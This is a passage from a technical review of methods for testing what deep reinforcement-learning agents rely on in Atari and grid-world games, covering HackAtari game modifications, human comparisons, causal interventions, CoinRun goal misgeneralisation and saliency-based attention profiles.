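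Dillies and colleagues propose two remedies. COMET could change the ball's speed in memory and check whether this directly changes the paddle's movement, or a language model could choose the more plausible rule. Changing the speed is the better test because it can show whether the speed affects the movement or is only correlated with it. The researchers had already altered memory values by hand to check the model, but had not yet built such changes into COMET.

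The work presents the extracted models but no agent trained to use them, so it does not yet show that a causal model would stop an agent from following the opponent. Even a correct model would help only if the agent planned with it or trained on situations where the opponent's paddle does not track the ball. An agent that learned from the score in ordinary Pong would still benefit from following the opponent's paddle.

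Training on such situations now takes much less computing time. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games, including Pong, so that researchers can change an object's position or speed between any two steps. A pixel-based PPO agent can complete 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. Researchers could train a Pong agent against an opponent that freezes at random moments, then compare its saliency maps with those of an agent trained on the normal game.

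## What can changing the game reveal, and where does it mislead?

The Pong opponent that freezes comes from HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games for testing trained agents. Researchers can also use it to check in other games whether an agent that plays well relies on something a good player wouldn't need. Finding out why an agent scores lower in an altered game takes more care than measuring the drop.

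### Overwriting the console's memory

HackAtari changes other games the same way it changes Pong, by overwriting the console's memory during play. In Freeway, for example, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive in line.

HackAtari makes some edits once, when a game starts, such as swapping the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, but must repeat others at every step. It can also change the reward without changing the game. Delfosse and colleagues' 2024 release had 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025 there were more than 224 variations, covering over 33 games.

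### Making the game easier

An agent may do worse in a changed game simply because the game is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tries to rule this out by focusing on simplifications, meaning changes that don't lower people's scores. If agents' scores fall after such a change, added difficulty is not the cause, and the agents probably relied on something inessential.

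The study tested agents on 17 games, with one to four variations of each. All the agents had trained only on the original games, most for 200 million frames. People recruited online played 15 of the games. After a practice period, each person played one original game for 15 minutes and then one variation of it for another 15. The paper reports both 128 and 134 players. According to its appendix, 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions.

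The table shows five results outside Pong. Each cell gives the average score on the original game, then on the changed one.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Human novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
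| Boxing: boxers' positions switched | 92 → 47 | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 | Not tested |
| StarGunner: flying enemies held still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 | Not tested |

Agents' scores usually fell sharply when the games were changed. IMPALA did best, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. People's scores rose in 13 of those 15 games.

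Deep agents fail on simplified games on average, but that doesn't reliably predict how a particular agent will respond to a particular change. IMPALA crossed the road in Freeway without trouble when the cars were stationary, and it boxed equally well from the other side of the ring. In the shooting game StarGunner, DQN and IMPALA scored several times as much when the flying enemies stayed still, as one would expect of agents that aim at them, while PPO lost most of its score.

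Freeway also shows that a single drop in score explains little. HackAtari has a second version with stationary cars, which, judging by its name, leaves them at the edge of the screen. On that version PPO scored 39, better than on the original game, while IMPALA scored only 11. PPO can therefore cross the road when the cars are stationary, which the first version alone would not have shown. Its trouble in the first version must have more to do with where the cars were standing.

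### Do objects help?

Agents that receive a list or simplified picture of the objects generally lost less of their score in the changed games, though not reliably. The concept-bottleneck agents described in the previous section lost less than 30 per cent of their score in 9 of the 15 games.

Changes of colour hardly affected PPO agents that saw every object as a white rectangle, which scored 96 in Boxing whether or not the player was red. But when the boxers switched positions, these agents' score fell to −65, far below the ordinary PPO agent's 57. They had trained for only 40 million frames, but they played the original game well. With both boxers drawn as white rectangles, the starting side may be the easiest way to tell them apart, and an agent that relied on it would confuse the two after the switch. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score also fell, to −53, for agents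 that saw the boxers in their own colours on a black background.

Nor did objects help in Kangaroo. The agents that saw white rectangles fell from 8,425 points to zero when the hazards disappeared.

### How good is the comparison with people?

The human scores show that most of the changed games are not harder for people, but the scores are less suited to comparing how well people and agents adapt.

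Everyone played the changed game last, after about half an hour of practice, which may explain some of the improvement. A group that played the original game in all three phases would have shown how much. Practice alone seems unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in Kangaroo, but it could explain smaller gains. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the changed game, whereas the agents' weights stayed fixed. The sample information page for Freeway states that all the cars are stopped, so at least some players knew about the change in advance.

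The novices' low scores cause another problem. The study measures the change in performance relative to random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

where $M$ and $R$ are the player's score and the random score on the original game, and $M'$ and $R'$ are the same on the changed one. In Boxing, people averaged −2.75 on the original game and −0.93 with the red boxer, while random play scored 1.50 and 1.06. The formula gives

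$$\frac{(-0.93 - 1.06) - (-2.75 - 1.50)}{4.25} = +0.53$$

which is an improvement of 53 per cent for players who did worse than random both times. They had no skill to lose. Recolouring a boxer obviously doesn't make the game much harder, but the human data add almost nothing to that judgement.

People's scores fell in two games, from 997 to 674 in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze, and slightly in Bank Heist with added police cars that chase the player. The study suggests that fatigue or habitual routes may explain the drop in Ms. Pac-Man. It still counts both changes as simplifications, although the new maze fails the study's own test for one.

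### When the points disappear

A change that makes a game easier for a person can make it harder for a trained agent. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey, and she can earn points on the way by punching monkeys and collecting fruit. Removing the monkeys and coconuts makes the climb safe but also takes away the points for punching monkeys. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, agents put killing enemies before rescuing the joey, so the change probably left them unable to do most of what they had learned.

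Removing the enemies from Seaquest had a similar effect. PPO's score fell from 1,836 to zero, while human scores rose from 2,626 to 12,192, presumably because people rescued divers instead. Shooting enemies is a legitimate way to score in Seaquest, so an agent that knows no other way has a narrow skill but hasn't been relying on a misleading cue.

Retraining can reveal whether a changed game is learnable at all. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents for 10 million frames on the original or the changed game:

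| Changed game | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the change | Trained and tested on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no hazards | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three games, PPO could learn the changed version, so the low scores in the middle column reflect a failure to carry skills over. In the last two, even agents trained on the changed game scored zero. Random play also scores zero, so an untrained agent may never score a point to learn from. People scored 12,200 and 50,000 on these two games because they understood where to go. A zero in the middle column could therefore come from an agent that learned a shortcut or from one that was never rewarded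 for climbing.

### A boxer of the wrong brightness

When the boxer was made red, all six kinds of deep agent in the study fell to about the level of random play. The agents see the game in greyscale, so to them the boxer had changed in brightness.

The agents appear to rely on brightness to identify the player, which is useful to know but doesn't show that they box badly. An agent could have learned the right distance from which to punch and when to step back, and still play at random if a change in brightness keeps it from finding its player on the screen.

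Changing several things at once makes the cause even harder to identify. The "no danger" version of Kangaroo removes the monkeys, the falling coconuts and the thrown coconuts. HackAtari can make each edit separately, so a researcher could run all eight combinations of the three edits and see which removal lowers the agent's score.

### Designing a better test

In the study, moving the shields in Space Invaders only 3 pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, and moving them 1 pixel cut it to 1,314. PPO's score fell from 1,406 to 1,158 with the 3-pixel shift but rose to 1,533 with the 1-pixel shift. People did slightly better with the shields moved. DQN did worse the further the shields moved, which is some evidence that their position affects how it plays.

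DQN might use the shields as landmarks to locate its ship, or it might have learned exactly where to shelter. Shifting a shield changes both the picture and the place that is safe from enemy fire, so the first step is to change one at a time. A researcher could edit the image to show the shields 3 pixels to the right while the game keeps them where they were, then move them in the game while the image shows them in their original position.

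The second step, as with Amidar's score display, is a matched control in which an irrelevant shape of similar size and brightness is moved by 3 pixels. If moving the shields changes the agent's chosen action on 30 per cent of frames, and moving the irrelevant shape changes it on 25 per cent, then only 5 percentage points are specific to the shields.

To compare actions, researchers restore the same saved moments with and without the change and record what the network chooses. This is more informative than the score, which can exaggerate small differences. If an agent makes a fatal mistake once in 1,000 decisions, its lives last 1,000 decisions on average. If a change raises the error rate to once in 100, the agent loses about 90 per cent of its playing time, and probably a similar share of its points, although it still avoids fatal mistakes in 99 per cent of its decisions. As in Pong, the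 direction in which the actions change is also informative. An agent that uses the shields as landmarks should misplace its ship by about as much as the shields have moved.

Finally, the test needs several agents trained separately from different random starting weights. Playing more games with one agent makes the result more precise only for that agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* describes its three seeds as separately trained agents in one place and as evaluation seeds in another, so it is unclear how well its results would hold for newly trained agents.

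### Bad eyes or bad judgement?

In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) separately measure problems with recognition, such as the Boxing agent's failure to locate its own character, and problems with decisions, where an agent sees everything it needs but draws the wrong conclusion.

They split the network into a recognition part $\rho$, the convolutional layers that turn the picture into features, and a decision part $\pi$, the later layers that turn features into actions. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best reward possible. For an agent with parts $\rho_0$ and $\pi_0$, it divides into

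$$R^{\text{rec}} = \max_{\rho,\pi} V(\rho,\pi) - \max_{\pi} V(\rho_0,\pi) \qquad\qquad R^{\text{dec}} = \max_{\pi} V(\rho_0,\pi) - V(\rho_0,\pi_0)$$

where $V$ is the expected reward. Recognition regret is what the agent would still lose if the best possible decisions followed from its existing features. Decision regret is what better decisions alone would recover.

To estimate decision regret and recognition regret on a changed game, the researchers freeze the recognition part of the network and retrain only the decision part on that game. The improvement is the decision regret. They then train a whole network on the changed game, and any further improvement is the recognition regret.

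Hüyük and colleagues tried this on a Pong game that always runs the same way and restarts after the first point. They added a progress bar to the screen that counted frames, so an agent could win by timing its moves and ignoring the ball. They also added distracting images that depended on the state of play. After training, they tested the agents either with new distractions or from new starting positions, which made the counter useless. Regret is scaled so that its largest possible value is 1.

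| What the agent could see | Change at test time | Total regret | Decision regret | Recognition regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | New starting positions | 0.655 | 0.652 | 0.003 |
| Everything | New distractions | 0.699 | 0.696 | 0.002 |
| Only the counter | New starting positions | 0.954 | 0.217 | 0.737 |
| Only the game itself | New starting positions | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Only the game itself | New distractions | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

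All these agents played almost perfectly in training. The agent that saw everything then failed badly on both tests, but retraining its later layers recovered nearly all of the lost performance, which shows that its features still contained what it needed. The agent that saw only the counter had no information about the ball, so the same retraining helped it much less. Both agents failed the same test, and their scores alone would not have shown that one needed different features while the other needed to use its features differently.

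As with a probe, finding useful information in the features doesn't show that the original agent used it. The method also requires further training on the changed game, and its result depends on where one divides the network. Still, it would work well in the case of the red boxer. If retraining only the later layers restored the score, the convolutional layers must still be detecting the boxer at his new brightness.

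### Changing the pill and the floor separately

The most direct way to find out which of two cues an agent follows is to change each one independently of the other. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), using small grid worlds in which they could replay any moment and alter it.

In one of these worlds, an agent walks down a grass or sand floor to a junction, then turns left or right to reach a reward pill. Agent A trained in mazes where the floor type always indicated which side the pill was on. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor type and pill side. In mazes like those A had trained on, when the pill was on the left, both agents went left with a probability of 0.996, so an observer could not tell them apart by their behavior.

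The researchers then set the pill's position at random, whatever the floor. B still reached a pill on the left with a probability of 0.996, but A only with a probability of 0.536. To calculate such figures, they average over the floors $f$ as often as each occurs overall:

$$P(\text{left} \mid do(\text{pill left})) = \sum_f P(\text{left} \mid f, \text{pill left})\,P(f)$$

Here $do$ marks a value that the experimenter sets rather than observes. If the two floors are about equally common and A follows the floor, it finds the pill on one type of floor and misses it on the other, so its success rate is about a half. Changing the floor at random confirmed that A follows it. A's choice matched the floor about 99 per cent of the time, while B's choice was unrelated to the floor.

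This procedure has an important advantage over removing a cue. Grass and sand were both familiar to A, so only their combination with the pill's position was new. B coped with every combination and so served as a control. The same procedure would also work for the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong.

Déletang and colleagues also intervened on the agent itself. In a second maze, the floor at the start of a wide corridor indicated which way to turn at the end. Two agents, one with a memory layer and one without, both chose correctly at least 97 per cent of the time. When the researchers pushed them to the opposite wall halfway through, the agent with memory still turned the right way, but the one without did so in at most 11 per cent of cases. It had been walking along the wall on the correct side, so its position stored the information. Both agents took the direct route in undisturbed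 runs, so only an intervention mid-run could reveal this.

One intervention may not be enough for a firm answer. In a third test, a red agent and a blue agent stepped left or right together, much as Pong's two paddles move together. One chose at random and the other usually copied it, but watching them did not reveal which was the leader. When the researchers forced the red agent left and the blue one went right, the probability that blue was the leader rose from 50 to 82 per cent. That is good evidence, but being sure would take several more interventions.

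### The coin and the end of the level

An agent may respond to an object without trying to reach it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that has become the standard example of this. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward.

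In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels of this kind and then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They still avoided enemies and jumped over gaps, so they had kept their skills but used them for the wrong purpose. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Both can produce the same low score, so the researchers counted them separately. From the score alone, DQN's zero on Freeway with stationary cars could be either.

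An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, so the agent's score alone doesn't show that it was seeking coins. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. They also saw the agent, in one level, keep jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

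Langosco and colleagues used a baseline that is a closer match. They calculated how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would pick it up by accident. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than such a policy would, so the coin may have had a little influence on them.

A coin can causally influence an agent's behaviour without the agent pursuing it. For example, an agent might run right and jump whenever a coin is just ahead. A saliency map would be bright over the coin, and moving the coin would change when the agent jumps, but the agent would run past any coin that its jump missed. An agent that pursues the coin should turn back for one behind it, climb to one above it and wait for an enemy to move out of the way. Testing for pursuit requires putting the coin in several places that call for different actions, then checking whether the agent's actions lead to the coin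 each time.

For comparison, Armstrong and colleagues trained another agent further on levels with moved coins, without any reward from the game, and had a person choose between two candidate goals. This agent turned back for the coin in the level where the ordinary agent stayed at the wall, and it collected 71.70 per cent of coins overall.

An agent that doesn't pursue the coin could have learned to "move right" or to "go to the tall wall at the end". Both goals predict the same behaviour in ordinary levels. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to separate them, and the results favoured "move right". They also used a maze game to test whether agents trained to reach a yellow line were following its colour or its shape. When the agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour influenced their choice more than shape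 did.

Varying the coin's position in training largely prevents goal misgeneralisation. The problem became much rarer when just 2 per cent of training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of a level coped with coins anywhere in it. The agent that jumped against the wall had trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the end of every one.

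## Can saliency become reliable if it is measured and tested?

Most of the claims examined so far came from people describing what they saw in one agent's maps. The most thorough attempt to improve on this is *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Beylier, Selder and colleagues released in November 2025 and published in revised form in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They propose five safeguards: turn the maps into numbers, compare groups of agents under controlled conditions, test the agents' behaviour, follow the agents throughout training, and repeat the results with several saliency methods.

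### From heatmaps to percentages

The numbers come from an attention profile, which gives each object's share of the saliency, averaged over many frames. Beylier and colleagues collect 50 frames of a game and label the pixels that belong to each object. Every frame has to contain all the objects, none of them overlapping, and every agent gets the same frames.

They then apply layer-wise relevance propagation twice. The first pass goes from the network's output to the 512 units of the last hidden layer and gives each unit $k$ a relevance $R_k$. They keep the smallest set $S$ of units that accounts for 90 per cent of the total. The second pass starts from each of these units separately, with a relevance of 1, and goes down to the pixels. If $R_p^{(k)}$ is what pixel $p$ receives from unit $k$, the score of object $o$ over the set of frames $X$ is

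$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

Take a single frame of Breakout and a layer with three units, whose relevances are 6, 3 and 1. The first two make up 90 per cent, so the third drops out. Suppose the remaining two units divide their relevance like this:

| | Bricks | Ball | Paddle | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit with relevance 6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
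| Unit with relevance 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The profile normally leaves out the background. The values for the three objects add up to 7.8, of which the bricks account for 42 per cent, the ball 38 and the paddle 19.

Because the formula adds up pixels, large objects have an advantage. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, who measured the relevance of objects in Breakout in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, corrected for size:

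$$r = \frac{R_o / A_o}{R_{\text{all}} / A_{\text{all}}}$$

Here $R_o$ and $A_o$ are the object's relevance and its number of pixels, and $R_{\text{all}}$ and $A_{\text{all}}$ are the same for the whole frame. Suppose a frame has 10,000 pixels, the wall covers 1,500 of them and gets 60 per cent of the relevance, and the ball covers 10 and gets 6 per cent. In an attention profile, the wall scores ten times as high as the ball. With the correction, the wall scores 4 and the ball 60. Both figures are correct, but the wall's 60 per cent share doesn't mean that the wall matters more to the agent than the ball.

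An object's size affects the profile even before an agent has learned anything. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their own version of Pong, the ball's share of the profile was already much larger in untrained networks. Comparing several agents on the same frames is safer because the objects are the same size for all of them.

### Recolouring the bricks

For their main Atari result, Beylier and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a relative of DQN that predicts the distribution of future reward instead of its average. Early in training, all four kinds of agent shifted their attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before their scores noticeably improved. The bricks' share of attention later rose again to about 60 per cent for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20 per cent for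 A2C and PPO. The final scores don't follow this division, with DQN reaching about 200 points and the other three about 400.

If the profiles reflect what the agents rely on, changing the look of the bricks should hurt DQN and QR-DQN more. The researchers recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

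For DQN and QR-DQN, $\Delta r$ approached −1 during training, meaning they lost nearly all their points. For A2C and PPO, it stayed around zero. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which cover a similar number of pixels, and this had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This control, which the Amidar score experiment lacked, rules out that DQN and QR-DQN fail whenever that many pixels change.

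### Four algorithms are few

In all four games they tested, Beylier and colleagues found that agents trained by the same algorithm had much more similar profiles than agents trained by different ones. The p-value was 0.01 in each game, the lowest possible with the 99 random reshufflings in their test.

There is much less evidence for the link between attention to bricks and fragility. Training ten agents per algorithm makes each algorithm's figures more precise, but there are still only four algorithms to compare. If two of the four are fragile, a measure unrelated to fragility would have a one-in-six chance of picking out the right two, because there are six possible pairs. DQN and QR-DQN also have a lot in common besides their attention to bricks. Both learn Q-values, and both train on a replay memory of stored past play, which A2C and PPO don't use.

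The revised paper adds an experiment that partly answers this objection. The researchers trained three DQN and three QR-DQN agents with each of four replay memory sizes: 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps. With the two larger memories, the bricks' share rose from about 25 per cent to about 60. DQN agents with small memories also coped better with recoloured bricks, while playing at a similar level. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. This is better evidence than the comparison between algorithms, because it changes only the memory size and keeps the learning rule the same.

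Lapuschkin and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2019, using memories of 50,000, one million and five million steps. Agents with the smallest memory put the least relevance on the tunnel through the wall. Those with the largest turned to it later, but more abruptly and strongly. Lapuschkin's team suggested that a small memory holds too little of the late stages of the game for an agent to learn about tunnels. Beylier and colleagues propose that an agent with a large memory keeps replaying rare but informative events, such as particular arrangements of bricks.

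### Red bricks that did no harm

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* includes a very similar test, in which HackAtari makes every brick red, but the results look quite different. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Agent | Original Breakout | All bricks red | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 (85 to 178) | 144 (91 to 215) | +17% |
| C51 | 41 (27 to 64) | 23 (12 to 37) | −44% |
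| MDQN | 284 (202 to 349) | 261 (176 to 331) | −8% |
| i-DQN | 259 (219 to 295) | 103 (63 to 173) | −60% |
| PPO | 391 (366 to 409) | 413 (396 to 424) | +6% |
| IMPALA | 303 (245 to 350) | 247 (175 to 322) | −18% |

The first four agents all belong to the DQN family. MDQN adds a term to the reward that penalises actions that are unlikely under the agent's current policy, and i-DQN learns a chain of Q-functions, each serving as the target for the next. Only i-DQN clearly got worse. PPO was robust in both studies, but DQN lost almost all of its performance in one and had no measurable loss in the other. Even the bottom of DQN's interval, 91 points, is far from a total failure.

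The new colours may explain the difference. The standard conversion to greyscale turns pure bright red into 76 on a scale of 255 and pure bright green into 150, so what matters to the agent is how bright the new bricks are and whether they still stand out from the black background. Beylier and colleagues describe their change as one of colour in the text, but as "brick occlusion" in the caption of an overview figure. If their new colour was close to black, the wall would have almost vanished, a much bigger change than turning it red.

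The studies also used different agents. Beylier and colleagues trained their own DQN agents with a replay memory of 100,000 steps, while the HackAtari study used ready-trained ones from a public collection. Replay memory is unlikely to explain why the public agents did better. DQN's usual memory holds a million steps, and if the public agents used it, they should be fragile, judging by the memory experiment.

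The studies also tested agents at different times. The HackAtari study tested finished agents over 30 games, with sticky actions. Beylier and colleagues tested every million steps during training, over ten games per agent, so their most severe losses may be specific to one stage of learning. Applying both colour changes to both sets of agents would show which of these differences matters. Until then, the Breakout result has been shown only for these DQN agents and this colour change, and it is too early to say that DQN in general depends on the look of the bricks.

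PPO is also robust only to changes to the bricks. When HackAtari changed the colour of the paddle and ball instead, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4 and DQN's from 123 to 4. PPO's profile, with most of its attention away from the bricks, fits this result, but one could guess without a saliency map that a Breakout agent has to see the ball.

### Two balls in Pong

Beylier and colleagues also built their own Pong so they could change the reward while keeping the picture almost the same. One version has the usual single ball. Another adds a second ball that carries no reward. In the third, the second ball passes through the opponent, and the agent gains a point each time it returns that ball and loses one each time it misses.

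The researchers trained 50 A2C agents on each version. When the second ball earned no points, the agents' profiles favoured the first ball, but the second still got a noticeable share of attention. When the second ball earned points, it got more attention than the first.

The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had more attention in their profiles. This was the first ball if the second had been worthless in training, and the second if it had earned them points. Agents trained with the worthless ball still sometimes went for it, which is consistent with the share of attention it still had.

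Attention and choice do agree, but much of that agreement is predictable from the rules of the game. Returning the rewarded second ball instead of missing it is worth two points at once. Returning the first ball avoids losing a point, but wins one only if the opponent then misses. Someone who knew this could have guessed which ball the agents would prefer without seeing a map, though not with certainty, because the rally ends for both balls when the first one gets past a paddle.

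The agents' interest in the worthless ball is more surprising, and Beylier and colleagues treat it as misplaced attention to an irrelevant cue. The agents could also be mistaking it for the other ball. The first ball is light grey and the second yellow, but the program converts the picture to greyscale before the agent sees it, which gives the balls brightness values of 236 and about 226 out of 255. They are then hard to tell apart except by their movement or by the opponent's paddle, which always lines up with the first ball.

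This also weakens the colour-swap control. According to the main text, swapping the balls' colours did not alter the agents' preferences, which would show that their choices did not depend on low-level cues. But the swap changes each ball's brightness by only about 4 per cent. The experiment in the appendix also differs from the one the main text implies. The researchers trained 20 new agents per version with the colours swapped from the start, and they report attention profiles, not choices of ball. These profiles show that the agents' attention follows the reward rather than a particular colour. Testing whether an agent recognises a ball by its brightness would require swapping the colours after training and repeating the 100 trials.

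### What a profile leaves out

In A2C and PPO, the last hidden layer feeds both the policy and the value estimate, so a profile read from this layer can't fully separate what the agent uses to choose an action from what it uses to predict its score. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024), an earlier study using the same Pong variants, describes its subject as the part of the network responsible for choosing actions, but its measurements also come from a hidden layer.

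In DQN and QR-DQN, the same layer feeds Q-values, which include the value of the state. The remaining bricks determine how many points are still available, so they should matter more to a Q-value than to a choice between left and right. Some of the gap between 60 and 20 per cent may come from this difference in outputs. That difference can't explain the memory experiment, because those agents all produced Q-values or their distributions. It also doesn't explain why recolouring the bricks ruined DQN's play.

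The rule for passing relevance down through the layers causes another problem. Beylier and colleagues count only positive contributions in every layer but the first. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) shows that maps made with this rule become more alike with each layer, whatever unit they started from. Suppose one unit passes 75 per cent of its relevance to the left half of the screen and 25 per cent to the right, and a second unit does the opposite. If each layer mixes the two halves in these proportions, the split after four layers is 53 to 47 for the first unit and 47 to 53 for the second.

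An Atari network has four layers of weights between the last hidden layer and the pixels, but the effect is probably weaker there because the network's filters are local and don't mix the whole screen like this. To the extent that it occurs, a profile describes what the early layers respond to more than what the agent uses to act. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of why methods of this type can do well when researchers cover parts of the image, yet produce nearly the same maps when researchers randomise the weights.

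It is therefore important that the results hold for other saliency methods. Beylier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. With all three, DQN and QR-DQN still favoured the bricks, and the Pong agents favoured the same ball as before. But SmoothGrad also raised the bricks' share of the saliency for A2C and PPO, and in the custom Pong all three methods put more than 60 per cent of the saliency on the background. The researchers cite relevance propagation's sharper focus on objects as support for choosing it, but this is a judgement about how sensible the maps look, not evidence that they are faithful.

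Saliency methods can also disagree. When Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated their Breakout analysis with gradients, the maps never responded to the tunnel, and the researchers concluded that relevance propagation gives clearer results. The disagreement could also mean that the tunnel's importance was in doubt and needed a test of behaviour, such as the one Foley, Tosch and colleagues ran with nearly finished tunnels.

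Finally, someone has to name the objects in advance. Anything unnamed counts as background and drops out of the profile, so Greydanus and colleagues' hint pixels would have disappeared unless someone had already suspected them. Including the background as a category, as Beylier and colleagues did in one check, would at least show that something was missing. Relations between objects are harder to include. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that a profile may obscure distances and speeds. An agent that moves towards the ball and one that lines up with the opponent's paddle could have the same profile, with attention split evenly between the ball and the paddle.

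### How much did the maps add?

In both experiments, the behavioural tests provided the evidence that a feature mattered to the agent. The researchers would have found the same weakness in DQN if they had recoloured the bricks without making a map. The maps helped by suggesting which feature to change.

Suggestions about what to test save little work in Breakout, where Beylier and colleagues named only four objects and recolouring each in turn is easy. They are more useful when there are many possibilities. With 30 objects on the screen, there are 435 pairs, and testing every pair on every agent would take a long time.

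Profiles may also be useful early in training, when behavioural tests give little information. An agent that scores two points on the original game and one on the changed game has a $\Delta r$ of −0.5, but the difference could easily be luck. The attention profiles were already changing at this stage. It is an open question whether these early changes predict how the finished agent will play, but the saved copies of the agents could be used to answer it.

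Nobody has yet measured how good the suggestions are. One could ask people who know the game but have seen no maps to list the features most likely to matter to an agent. A second list would come from the agent's attention profile. Changing each feature on both lists would show which list contains more of the features the agent depends on.
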